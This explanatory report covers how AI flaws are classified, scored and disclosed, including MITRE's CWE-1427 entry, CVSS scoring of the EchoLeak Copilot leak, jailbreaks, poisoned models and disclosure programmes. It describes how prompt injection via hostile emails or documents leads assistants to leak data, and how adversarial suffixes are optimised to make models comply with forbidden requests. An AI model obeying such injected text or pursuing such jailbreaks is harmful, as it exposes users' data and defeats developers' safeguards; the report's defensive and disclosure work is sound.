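The 2023 proposals described an attack, while the CWE lists mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities, so somebody had to find the mistake behind the attack and decide whose it was. MITRE's *CWE-1427* places the mistake in the product that builds the prompt. Its official name is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and it gives "prompt injection" only as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term that also covers attacks on other weaknesses. MITRE was less strict with older entries, such as those for command injection and path traversal, whose official names include the popular term in brackets.

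The formal submission and the group's review also involved deciding where the entry belonged in the list. MITRE put it under command injection (CWE-77), treating a prompt as a kind of command. It classified the entry at the "Base" level of detail, which means it should be specific enough to suggest ways of finding and preventing the weakness. The placement makes sense for the attack but is less helpful for the remedy because, according to the entry itself, a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious.

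The remedies show the same difficulty. In the January 2026 edition, one example was a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. A user types an instruction after one of the numbers, and the chatbot adds a pirate poem to its answer. The remedy is to reject any input except "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because the program needs nothing else. In the other example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its instructions and reveals it when a user asks. The improved version instructs the agent to refuse such requests, but an attacker can try to get around that instruction too. MITRE also suggested keeping secrets out of the instructions altogether. It rated careful input sanitising as highly effective, which is reasonable for the program that needs only two numbers but optimistic for an assistant that has to accept ordinary sentences.

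The reviewers did not fully settle the entry's scope. The description mentions the risk of untrusted text from outside sources such as Wikipedia, and the references include a well-known paper on indirect prompt injection. Yet according to the guidance on choosing a label, indirect injection may be a different weakness. Two records from November 2026 show how this affects labeling. In OpsTree REMS, a user could type a message that made a chat assistant reveal its hidden instructions, and CWE-1427 fits well. In DeepSeek-Reasonix, the hostile text apparently came from a document that the program loaded. The CNA, VulDB, used CWE-1427 but added CWE-349, for accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. A more cautious CNA might have used only CWE-349.

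MITRE has edited CWE-1427 in four later releases. It updated the references in September 2025. In December it changed the real-world examples and the information on whether the weakness is a root cause or the result of another mistake (it can be either). In April 2026 it changed the entry's relationships, probably because it was creating new groups for AI, and in October it revised the worked examples. MITRE still lists the entry as "Incomplete". It has also done little to connect the entry with its other catalogues. For example, the entry's page in D3FEND, MITRE's collection of defensive techniques, lists no related defence.

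### Four entries for AI

CWE 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, counts four weaknesses as specific to AI.

| Entry | Released | The mistake | MITRE's advice on using it as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | March 2018 | Not properly detecting or handling inputs altered to fool a recognition system | Allowed in limited cases, after careful review |
| CWE-1426 | July 2024 | Not checking a generative model's output well enough | Discouraged |
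| CWE-1427 | November 2024 | Building prompts so that a model confuses other people's text with the developer's instructions | Allowed |
| CWE-1434 | September 2025 | Choosing settings that make a model's output wrong or unexpected too often | Allowed |

The oldest of the four entries, CWE-1039, covers adversarial examples. CVE Find's *CWE-1039 Detail* (2018) dates it to 29 March 2018. According to MITRE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, it belongs to the abstract "Class" level, so it is broader than the other three. It can still describe a flaw in a real product, such as the one covered by OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644*. That flaw, in Microsoft's face and fingerprint sign-in system, Windows Hello, let an attacker at the computer impersonate someone else. But CWE-1039 does not specify how much detection is adequate, so developers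 learn from it that altered inputs are dangerous but learn much less about what to change.

The working group wrote CWE-1426 in June and July 2024, while it also had Rattray's submission. According to MITRE's *CWE-1426*, the project's leaders and many of the group's members preferred to publish the entry quickly and add to it later. It was submitted on 2 July and released on 16 July. Because of that speed, it came with a warning not to use it as a label, since MITRE expected to change it and thought people would misread it. The entry covers only missing or weak checks on a model's output, such as when a chat program displays an answer without removing code that a browser would run.

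MITRE suggested other labels instead, including command injection for most prompt injection attacks. The April 2025 edition still included that advice, five months after CWE-1427 came out. A CNA that followed it would have given a flaw the general number when a specific one existed. This is another reason not to read much into the small number of records under CWE-1427.

CWE-1434 took much longer, even though Lily Wong of MITRE submitted it a week after Rattray's proposal. A subgroup met regularly from February to August 2025 to develop it, according to MITRE's *CWE-1434*. The entry concerns settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. In MITRE's example, a coding assistant's temperature is 1 by default and can be set as high as 2. Setting it to 1.5 makes the assistant much more likely to recommend a software package that doesn't exist. An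 attacker who guesses the invented name can publish a malicious package under it, which the user's computer may then download and run. MITRE's improved version sets the temperature to 0.2.

Lowering the temperature reduces this risk without removing it, and MITRE acknowledges that nobody can know the best value without testing. The entry does not define what error rate is "unacceptably high". It also includes training settings such as the learning rate, which has no effect when a finished model answers a question. MITRE had no clear CVE example when it published the entry. It plausibly explained that reports tend to describe the harm, and that an outside researcher who cannot see a product's settings may never learn that they caused it.

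These four entries form one of two groups in a new view, CWE-1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. A view is a selection of entries for a particular audience, in this case developers, customers, teachers and researchers. This one contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses that the CWE had at the time. The other group holds 13 older weaknesses that often appear in AI products. One is running a program with unnecessary privileges, CWE-250. People who work on AI use the term "Excessive Agency" for agents with more access or freedom than their job requires, so MITRE could add it to this entry as an alternative name.

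Three of the four AI-specific entries are also in the general group, which is supposed to hold weaknesses that frequently appear in products without AI. One of them, an unsuitable temperature setting, can hardly be common in such products. The view also has no separate entries for poisoning, backdoors, jailbreaks or models that reveal their training data. MITRE prohibits CNAs from using the groups as labels, so they cannot fill these gaps that way.

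### Turning attacks into weaknesses

According to CWE's note on gaps in AI research, these entries are missing mainly because most recent work describes attacks or the design of AI systems rather than the underlying mistakes. MITRE's notes on CWE-1426 add that this is normal for a new technology. Early researchers focus on what an attacker can do and how to stop it, and leave root causes for later. There may also be too few real cases with enough detail to reveal a pattern. MITRE derived its first weakness types from a large stock of real cases, but few records carry CWE-1427 so far. The shortage is worse for jailbreaks because CNAs usually refuse to assign them CVE IDs.

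Some AI weaknesses that seem to be missing from the CWE list turn out to be covered already. MITRE thinks many flaws that people call prompt injection are ordinary injection flaws in which the hostile input arrives through a model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, where an attacker stores hostile text in a database and a program later puts it into a query. In such cases the existing CWE entry may be the right one. Jailbreaks and poisoning are harder to classify, as an attempt to write entries for them shows.

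A simple entry for jailbreaks might read "The product uses a language model that answers requests its developer has prohibited". This is worded like a weakness but describes only the result the developer wanted to avoid, so readers would learn nothing new from it. The same answer could also be a weakness in one company's chatbot and a normal feature of another's.

"The product relies only on a model's training to block prohibited answers" is better, because it names a design decision that somebody can change, for example by checking each answer before the user sees it. But CWE-1426 already covers products that don't check output well enough against a content policy. If a company has added a filter, an analyst would have to decide whether a successful jailbreak proves that the filter was inadequate, much as a CNA has to decide when a defence is "fundamentally ineffective". And if a user runs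 an open model on their own computer, there may be no surrounding product to check the answers.

Another version, "The developer used too narrow a range of examples to train the model to refuse", comes closest to a root cause, since many jailbreaks work by making a request look unlike the training examples. But nobody knows how wide a range would be enough. The person who finds a jailbreak also usually can't see the training data, so they can't confirm that this was the mistake.

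Poisoning is easier to write as a weakness. The attacker plants bad training examples, and the developer's mistake might be "training a model on data from untrusted sources without checking its origin or integrity". A bank that trained a fraud detector on reports from the public could act on that description. CWE-349, the second label on the DeepSeek-Reasonix record, already describes a similar mistake.

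This entry would work badly for large language models. Their developers train on too much web text to check page by page, so almost every such model would have the weakness, and the label would not distinguish careless developers from careful ones. Checking where data came from also fails when an attacker has changed a page on a genuine website. The label is also hard to apply when a company downloads someone else's backdoored model, because the mistake happened in a training process that the company never saw. The CWE can include such mistakes, since its hardware view covers manufacturing, but outsiders would rarely have the evidence to assign the label.

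MITRE could still publish broad entries for both flaws, as it did for adversarial examples. A broad entry would give researchers a shared label for counting cases and might attract the examples needed to write a better one. But a label that only restates the attack gives developers little help, and people tend to use vague labels once they exist. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three records that use CWE-1426 despite MITRE's advice against it, including one from November 2025 for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code. There are only three, however, and some may use the entry correctly.

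### CWE 5.0

MITRE changed the format of the whole list to Schema 8.0 in CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026. Programs rely on the format to find each piece of information in the list. According to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026), 1,179 of the list's 1,477 entries had major changes.

The clearest benefit for AI is that entries can use stages specific to AI development. Each CWE entry states when a mistake can arise and when developers can prevent or detect it. The older stages came from ordinary software, so CWE-1426's advice on choosing training examples was under "Build and Compilation". CWE-1427 now lists training as a stage at which the weakness can arise and prompting as a stage for testing. CWE-1434 has a stage for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. MITRE has not converted everything, and CWE-1434's note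 about settings chosen during training is still under "Build and Compilation". An entry for poisoning could now at least list the mistake under the right stage of a model's development.

MITRE also added "dimensions", which identify the aspects of a weakness that an entry focuses on, such as a behaviour, a resource or a technology. MITRE can also use them to explain how two related entries differ. For CWE-1427 and its parent, it could state that the prompt is a more specific resource than a command. This would help an analyst choose between the two, but it would not settle which one applies when a model follows hostile text and then runs a command.

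A new relationship called "Overlaps" is for the uncommon case where entries partly cover the same weakness and neither is a narrower version of the other. It could suit AI entries, where failing to separate instructions in a prompt often occurs together with failing to check the output. MITRE has not used it for CWE-1427, which is still listed as a child of command injection.

Some of the changes can break existing tools. MITRE replaced the term "Category" with "Grouping", partly because people confused categories with the "Class" level, so a program that searches for the old name will find nothing. MITRE published a draft in September so that companies could prepare, and released CWE 4.21 on the same day as 5.0 for anyone still using the old format. Some of the new information has no full equivalent in the old format and may appear there only as a note or in a reduced form. A company that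 stays with 4.21 may be unable to search for, say, every weakness that arises during training.

CWE 5.0 also adds 16 weaknesses, including the hardware entry CWE-1461. MITRE does not identify any of them as an AI weakness in its overview of the release, but one or more could be. The previous release, 4.20, introduced the AI view but added no weaknesses.

### One group for every kind of technology

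On 3 September 2026 MITRE launched the CWE Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to bring together work that separate groups had done on software, hardware, AI and other fields. Its aims include better definitions and more accurate use of CWE labels. Core members are to meet for an hour a month and contribute between meetings, and the wider community can attend quarterly workshops.

A joint group suits AI in some ways. Many flaws in AI products, such as MoviePilot's, combine a model's mistake with an older software mistake, and a group that knew only one field might label them badly. Hardware specialists also have experience writing entries for mistakes that happen before a product exists. But an hour a month is not much time to cover every kind of technology, since the AI subgroup needed about six months of regular meetings to finish CWE-1434 alone. Difficult entries will probably still need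 small teams of specialists, like the 26 people who worked on CWE-1461.

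## Can CVSS score an AI flaw?

A CWE label identifies the type of mistake behind a flaw, but security teams also have to decide which flaws to deal with first, and they often start with CVSS scores. To produce a score, someone has to specify how an attack works and what the victim loses. That was easy for React2Shell, but Microsoft and the NVD gave different answers for a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant.

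### What the score measures

CVSS scores show how severe one vulnerability is relative to others, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. The base score, which is the number people usually quote, covers only the properties that stay the same over time and assumes the reasonable worst case across the places where people use the product. Scorers can adjust it for changing facts, such as whether exploit code exists, and for one organisation's circumstances. The NVD has traditionally supplied only base scores, so organisations have to make those adjustments themselves.

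In version 3.1, seven of the eight properties have numerical values. The eighth, scope, records whether the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, and its value changes the formula.

| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 if the scope changes) |
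| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The calculation, which also appears in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, goes as follows:

1. Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
2. Impact = 6.42 × combined loss. If the scope changes, impact = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵
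3. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
4. Base score = impact + exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero, the score is 0.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* drops the scope metric. Scorers instead rate the losses in the vulnerable system separately from those in any other systems. They also record whether the attack depends on special conditions and whether a user takes part actively or only passively. Version 4.0 no longer uses a simple formula. Software such as a Debian Linux package reduces the scorer's choices to a six-digit code, looks up the code's starting score in a table, and adjusts it slightly.

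### EchoLeak, scored twice

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. The EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider obtain some of that information through prompt injection, by sending an email that contained instructions for the assistant. According to a social media post quoted on Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* page, the email could sit unread until the employee asked Copilot a routine question and Copilot pulled the email into the prompt.

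GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the scores from both organisations. Both recorded that the attack came over a network, was not complicated, and needed no account or user interaction. Both also recorded a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability.

| Step | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 3.89 |
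| Combined loss | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60 |
| Total | 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.29 | 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.48 |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Scope accounts for most of the gap. If the NVD had changed only the scope, its score would have been 8.6, and if it had changed only integrity, 8.2. Neither organisation explains its choices in the record, but both positions are reasonable. Copilot is the vulnerable component, and the emails and documents belong to other Microsoft services, which suggests a change of scope. But Copilot had permission to read them, so the attacker arguably never got beyond what Copilot controlled. Integrity is also debatable, because the hostile text changed what the assistant did but perhaps no stored data.

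Microsoft and the NVD also both scored the flaw as needing no user interaction, which is debatable. "User interaction" means that someone other than the attacker has to take part. If the employee's routine question counts, Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5.

Version 4.0 handles this a little better, because scorers can record the interaction as passive. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw's version 4.0 score as "pending analysis". Applying the NVD's choices to version 4.0 gives a score of 8.7, or 7.1 if the interaction is recorded as passive.

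The disagreement did little harm in this case, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers had no patch to install. If they had, a company that patches critical flaws first might have installed it earlier or later depending on which score it used. Flaws will probably get a second score less often now that NIST scores fewer records.

### Scoring a jailbreak

EchoLeak involved a clear loss of confidentiality, but a typical jailbreak does not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its impact is therefore zero, and so is its CVSS score, no matter what the chatbot explained.

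A scorer might object that the developer lost control of its product's output, which is a loss of integrity. The same jailbreak then has several possible scores, assuming the attacker works over a network, needs no privileges or help from a user, and does not change the scope.

| Loss of integrity | Attack complexity low | Attack complexity high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 5.3 | 3.7 |
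| High | 7.5 | 5.9 |

The choice of column depends largely on how often the jailbreak works. Low complexity means that the attacker can expect repeated success, which is untrue of a jailbreak that rarely works. But a script can keep trying until it succeeds, so the choice also depends on whether the scorer considers one attempt or the whole series. Version 4.0 can record that an attacker may need several attempts, for example to win a race between two operations, but only as a yes or no, so attacks that succeed 1 per cent and 60 per cent of the time could get the same value.

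The table also leaves out the people most likely to be hurt. If a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write a convincing scam, the victims may never have used the chatbot. Version 4.0 covers losses in other computer systems, but the victims' computers may be working normally. Version 4.0 also has an optional "Safety" metric for physical injury, but according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, supplemental metrics like this one do not change the score. As with Spectre, the score also does not reflect how many people the flaw affects.

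### Scoring a poisoned model

A poisoned model can cause a definite loss. The model in the earlier example, altered to approve any payment request containing a certain phrase, causes a high loss of integrity. If the attack consists of sending such a request, its CVSS score is 7.5.

But a scorer could also say the attack starts earlier, when somebody at the bank downloads the altered file. The download then counts as user interaction, which lowers the score to 6.5. If the scorer treats the payment system as separate from the model, the scope changes and the score for sending the phrase rises to 8.6. And if the altered model only gives a wrong answer about the moon landing, as Mithril Security's did, a scorer might rate the loss of integrity as low, which gives 5.3.

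These differences arise because a model's weights do nothing until someone builds a product around them. Prompt injection shows this even more clearly. If the attack is easy and the scope doesn't change, prompt injection against the same model might score 5.3 in a chatbot that can only give a misleading answer, 7.5 in an assistant that can read a mailbox, and 9.8 in an agent that can run any command on a server.

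A base score for the model itself would have to reflect the reasonable worst case, and someone has probably given almost every popular model powerful tools. Most prompt injection flaws would then score close to 10, so the scores would not help anyone decide what to fix first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends that users adjust scores to their own systems, but to do this they need to know what their agents can reach. This is a good reason to score products such as Copilot, whose makers know what access they have given the model.

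### Tests on attacks against language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS and three other methods on 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. DREAD rates an attack out of 10 on five qualities, such as damage and how easily others could reproduce it. OWASP Risk Rating uses more factors, including harm to a company's reputation. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree.

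The raters were three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity. The researchers averaged the systems' ratings and checked their reasoning. The researchers then measured how much each factor varied between attacks, on the theory that a factor with nearly the same value for every attack cannot help rank them.

Many scoring factors varied little across the 56 attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of them, and DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9. A proof of concept existed for 53, so SSVC's exploitation factor rarely distinguished between attacks. Among the CVSS factors, attack complexity varied most. Published CVSS scores ranged from 6.9 to 8.5 for jailbreaks that require access to the model's internals and from 5.4 to 8.2 for those that only require querying it.

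The real spread of scores is wider, because some of the published scores don't match the factor values listed beside them. By the official formula, two jailbreaks in the second group score 5.8, not 7.2, and a third scores 3.7, not 5.4. In the first group, four attacks have identical factor values, but three are listed at 7.5 and the fourth at 7.1. Correcting these errors does not change the finding that many individual factors hardly vary.

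A bigger problem is that the raters were AI systems. Before the main test, the researchers compared the systems' answers with existing ones for nine ordinary CVE records. The CVSS values matched completely for seven records, but the models may have seen those scores in training. The SSVC answers matched completely for only one. The researchers also influenced some ratings. When GPT-4o found no loss of integrity in one group of jailbreaks, they asked it a leading question and it changed its answer. Human scorers would dispute whether a jailbreak harms integrity, so the study shows little about how well they would agree.

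Low variation is not necessarily a fault either. Almost all attacks on online chatbots come over a network, so it is correct to score them that way. But Mansour Bahar and Wazan make some sensible suggestions, such as including success rates and considering what data the model was trained on.

### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP has developed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) announced the current version, 0.8, in March. The method starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do:

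- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- access to tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of context
- unpredictable behaviour
- opaque decisions
- lasting memory
- changing identities
- working with other agents
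- modifying itself

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit, with 0.97 as the default. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

For EchoLeak, the starting point would be the version 4.0 score of 8.7. A lenient assessor might give Copilot half a point each for language, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, a total of 2.5. A stricter one might give a full point each for context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and half a point each for autonomy, language and identity, a total of 5.5. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, the results are:

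- Lenient: 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 9.0
- Strict: 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 9.4

The two assessors disagreed on six of the ten factors, but their final scores differed by only 0.4 because a high CVSS score leaves little room for the factors to raise it. If they had counted the employee's question as passive interaction and started from 7.1, the final scores would have been 7.8 and 8.6. Existing disagreements about CVSS therefore matter more here than the added factors.

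The new factors matter most for flaws with low CVSS scores. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. This flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS and 7.1 on AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by reducing its autonomy or memory, because patching the flaw alone would not help much. This is useful advice that can't be drawn from a CVSS base score.

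But the formula also narrows the range of scores. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are critical. Any flaw with the first example's factor total of 9 and the default multiplier would score at least 8.7 before mitigation, however trivial it was. The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, so a flaw with strong defences can't score above 6.7, which is only medium, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. OWASP calls the mitigation factor's lower limit of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work.

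There is little evidence that assessors would agree on a score. In December 2025 OWASP asked contributors to rank the ten types of risk by severity. The average ranks were close together, which OWASP takes as support for its approach, but they would also be close if contributors disagreed and their answers cancelled out. The survey also did not have several people score the same flaw. Contributors ranked goal manipulation among the three most serious risks, but it has the lowest score in the worked examples. However, those examples describe single scenarios rather than whole types of risk.

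### Decision trees and evidence of attacks

Some methods, such as SSVC, avoid a severity score. An organisation answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action. A software maker considers whether attackers are using the flaw, how useful it is to them, how much control they gain and whether it threatens public safety. It then defers the fix, schedules it, releases it outside the normal cycle or acts immediately. Organisations that use the software have their own tree, which includes how exposed their system is and how the flaw would affect people. This lets them take an agent's permissions into account without expressing them as a number.

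CISA publishes its answers to some SSVC questions for individual CVE records. For EchoLeak, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that attackers could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was "total". Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which keeps a history of the record, shows that CISA first called the impact "partial" and changed its answer within three days. SSVC does not remove the uncertainty about what an attacker gains by controlling an assistant's answers. It also has no question about success rates, and its outcomes assume that there is a fix to write or install.

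The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) gives an estimate of 0.7 per cent for another information leak in Copilot, as of August 2026. According to GCVE, EchoLeak's estimate was 7.2 per cent on 16 November 2026, higher than about 94 per cent of vulnerabilities. This high estimate is odd because Microsoft had recorded an official fix in June 2025 and nobody outside Microsoft can run the old version. It may reflect attention to the flaw or attempts to copy it, but it is of little use to Copilot customers.

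EPSS covers only flaws with CVE identifiers, so it has no estimate for most jailbreaks. It also depends on evidence of past attacks, which is harder to collect for AI. Sensors can recognise the unusual message that exploited React2Shell, but a hostile email to an AI assistant may look like an ordinary one. The assistant's provider may be the only one with logs that show what happened.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue has the same gaps. EchoLeak does not qualify because CISA rated its exploitation as "none". If attackers had used it before Microsoft repaired its servers, CISA could have added an entry warning agencies to check what had leaked, but the usual instruction to apply the vendor's remedy would have given them nothing to do.

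## How are AI flaws reported and fixed?

A flaw gets an identifier or a score only after somebody reports it. People who find flaws argued with software makers for decades about who should hear of a flaw first and how long it should stay secret. The customs they settled on depend on the maker being able to confirm the flaw, fix it and send the fix to users, and each of these steps is harder with an AI model.

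### How software makers came to accept outside reports

CERT/CC, founded in 1988, passed reports of software flaws to vendors privately and usually published nothing until a fix was ready. Critics said this gave vendors little reason to hurry. From 1993, many people who found flaws instead posted full details on the mailing list Bugtraq, so that administrators could protect themselves and vendors would feel pressure to act. Vendors objected that the details also helped attackers, and in 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy".

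Deadlines settled much of the dispute. In 2000 rain.forest.puppy, who had described SQL injection two years earlier, published a policy that gave makers five working days to answer a report. CERT/CC announced the same year that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. Google's Project Zero chose 90 days in 2014. Makers accepted deadlines largely because they often got no warning otherwise, and they could still negotiate the details. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to patch it. Microsoft complained publicly, and Project Zero then allowed up to 14 extra days for makers whose patch was nearly ready. Research cited in *FLARE-AI* found that companies released patches much faster when outsiders disclosed flaws.

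Two international standards describe the resulting practice. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the flaw internally. Companies could accept both fairly easily because people from the industry had helped write them and neither sets a fixed deadline.

People who found flaws also needed protection from the companies they were helping. Testing somebody else's system can break computer-crime laws, and in 2005 Cisco went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from discussing a flaw in its routers. Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules. Companies give up little by making this promise, and without it careful researchers may keep their findings to themselves. In 2022 the US Department of Justice also told prosecutors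 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main US computer-crime law.

Bug bounties took longer to spread. Netscape paid for reports about its browser in 1995, but Google began paying only in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. By then researchers could sell flaws to brokers, so companies were competing with brokers for them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* cites research finding that bounties also bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than internal security work.

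### Who receives a report about a model?

Suppose a travel company offers a booking assistant that uses another company's model and runs on a third company's servers. The assistant follows instructions hidden in a hotel review and reveals a customer's itinerary. The travel company can limit what the assistant reads, and the model's developer can train the model to resist such text better. The hosting company can probably do little unless its own software mixed up customers' data. But the person who finds the flaw sees only a chat window and may not know which model the assistant uses.

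The travel company is usually the best first contact because it can limit the damage fastest. The developer also needs to know, since other companies' assistants may have the same problem. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends that application makers either forward such reports or tell finders which models they use.

Of the 264 companies in the same study that make AI products, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies, although companies that don't mention them may still act on reports. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection flaw that its policy did not explicitly cover.

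CERT/CC has seen similar problems with other new technologies. According to its *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, new vendors are often surprised that outsiders report flaws at all, and some go through something like the stages of grief. CERT/CC also says that people in AI do not always agree on what a disclosure policy should require.

Finders who locate a reporting channel face widely varying forms. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE's AI incident form. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but lacked fields for other details that developers need, such as the model's version and whether the finder used it through the developer's website or another company's product. The finder's location can also matter, because laws differ by jurisdiction.

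### Reproducing a result that varies

Someone who finds an ordinary bug can often send steps that reproduce it every time, but an attack on a model may work only on some attempts. Under its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI pays for attacks that hijack an AI agent only if the behaviour occurs at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

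Ten attempts are too few to apply the 50 per cent threshold reliably. An attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times out of ten, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding fewer than five times. With 100 attempts, the weaker attack's chance of succeeding at least half the time falls to about 3 per cent.

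The threshold makes sense for engineers, who have to see the behaviour before they can study it, but it is a poor measure of danger because attackers can keep repeating an attack that rarely works.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a way to settle disagreements about evidence of AI flaws. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the purpose and limits that a developer has stated in a model card, a document describing the model. In their example, everyone expects a spam filter to make mistakes, so a report that it missed one email is nearly useless, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable.

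The finder would submit a set of inputs and outputs, and the developer would check whether they show the claimed behaviour and whether it contradicts the model card. The developer could reject the report if, for instance, the finder had picked the worst few answers out of thousands. The finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the developer's confidential data without publishing it. An appeal would help when only the developer can verify a flaw and the developer has a reason to deny it.

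The proposal depends heavily on the model card, so a developer could avoid many reports by promising very little in it. Cattell and colleagues would partly prevent this by extending the card to cover any use that becomes common. A hacking event at DEF CON 32 tested the process with model cards, statistical reports and a panel for disputes. According to *FLARE-AI*, the event showed that such a process is feasible at scale. A company might still be less willing to accept a panel's decision about its main commercial product.

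Collecting statistical evidence can also look like an attack. A researcher who sends the same forbidden request hundreds of times may lose the account before finishing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) therefore proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Among the policies reviewed in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 67 per cent of those that mentioned AI flaws had some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

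A company can waive only its own legal claims, so a researcher may still face criminal charges. For example, if a researcher gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material, keeping the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI's reporting form includes a question about such material at the start, and it directs anyone who has found some to the proper authorities without accepting the report.

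### When one input works on several models

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) showed how an attack developed on one model can work on others. They added a string of apparently meaningless text to the end of a forbidden request. Using open models, whose weights they could inspect, they repeatedly tried small changes to the string and kept the one that did most to make the model likely to begin its answer with agreement, such as "Sure, here is". By using many requests and more than one model, they found strings that did not depend on one model's quirks. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they could not see, though much more often on some than on others.

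Somebody who finds such a string has to tell several competing developers, and every company that builds on their models may also be affected. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder usually has to fill in a separate form for each one. Teams that use AI may not hear about flaws from researchers either. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a thought experiment about giving machine-learning flaws CVE identifiers, noted that academic researchers knew of many such flaws but had no clear way to tell the people who ran the systems.

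Longpre and colleagues (2025) made three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which followed a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI:

- Finders should use a standard report and follow agreed rules for testing.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbour.
- Shared infrastructure should pass reports to everyone affected.

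*FLARE-AI*, whose lead authors include Longpre, turns the first and third proposals into a working system. The finder states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. The finder must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The system produces a machine-readable report, which the finder can download or send to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases.

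CERT/CC is one recipient of these reports, which it takes through its existing system for coordinating disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI security response team review the reports and, where justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. This coordination matters because someone who finds a flaw in one product rarely checks whether other products share it.

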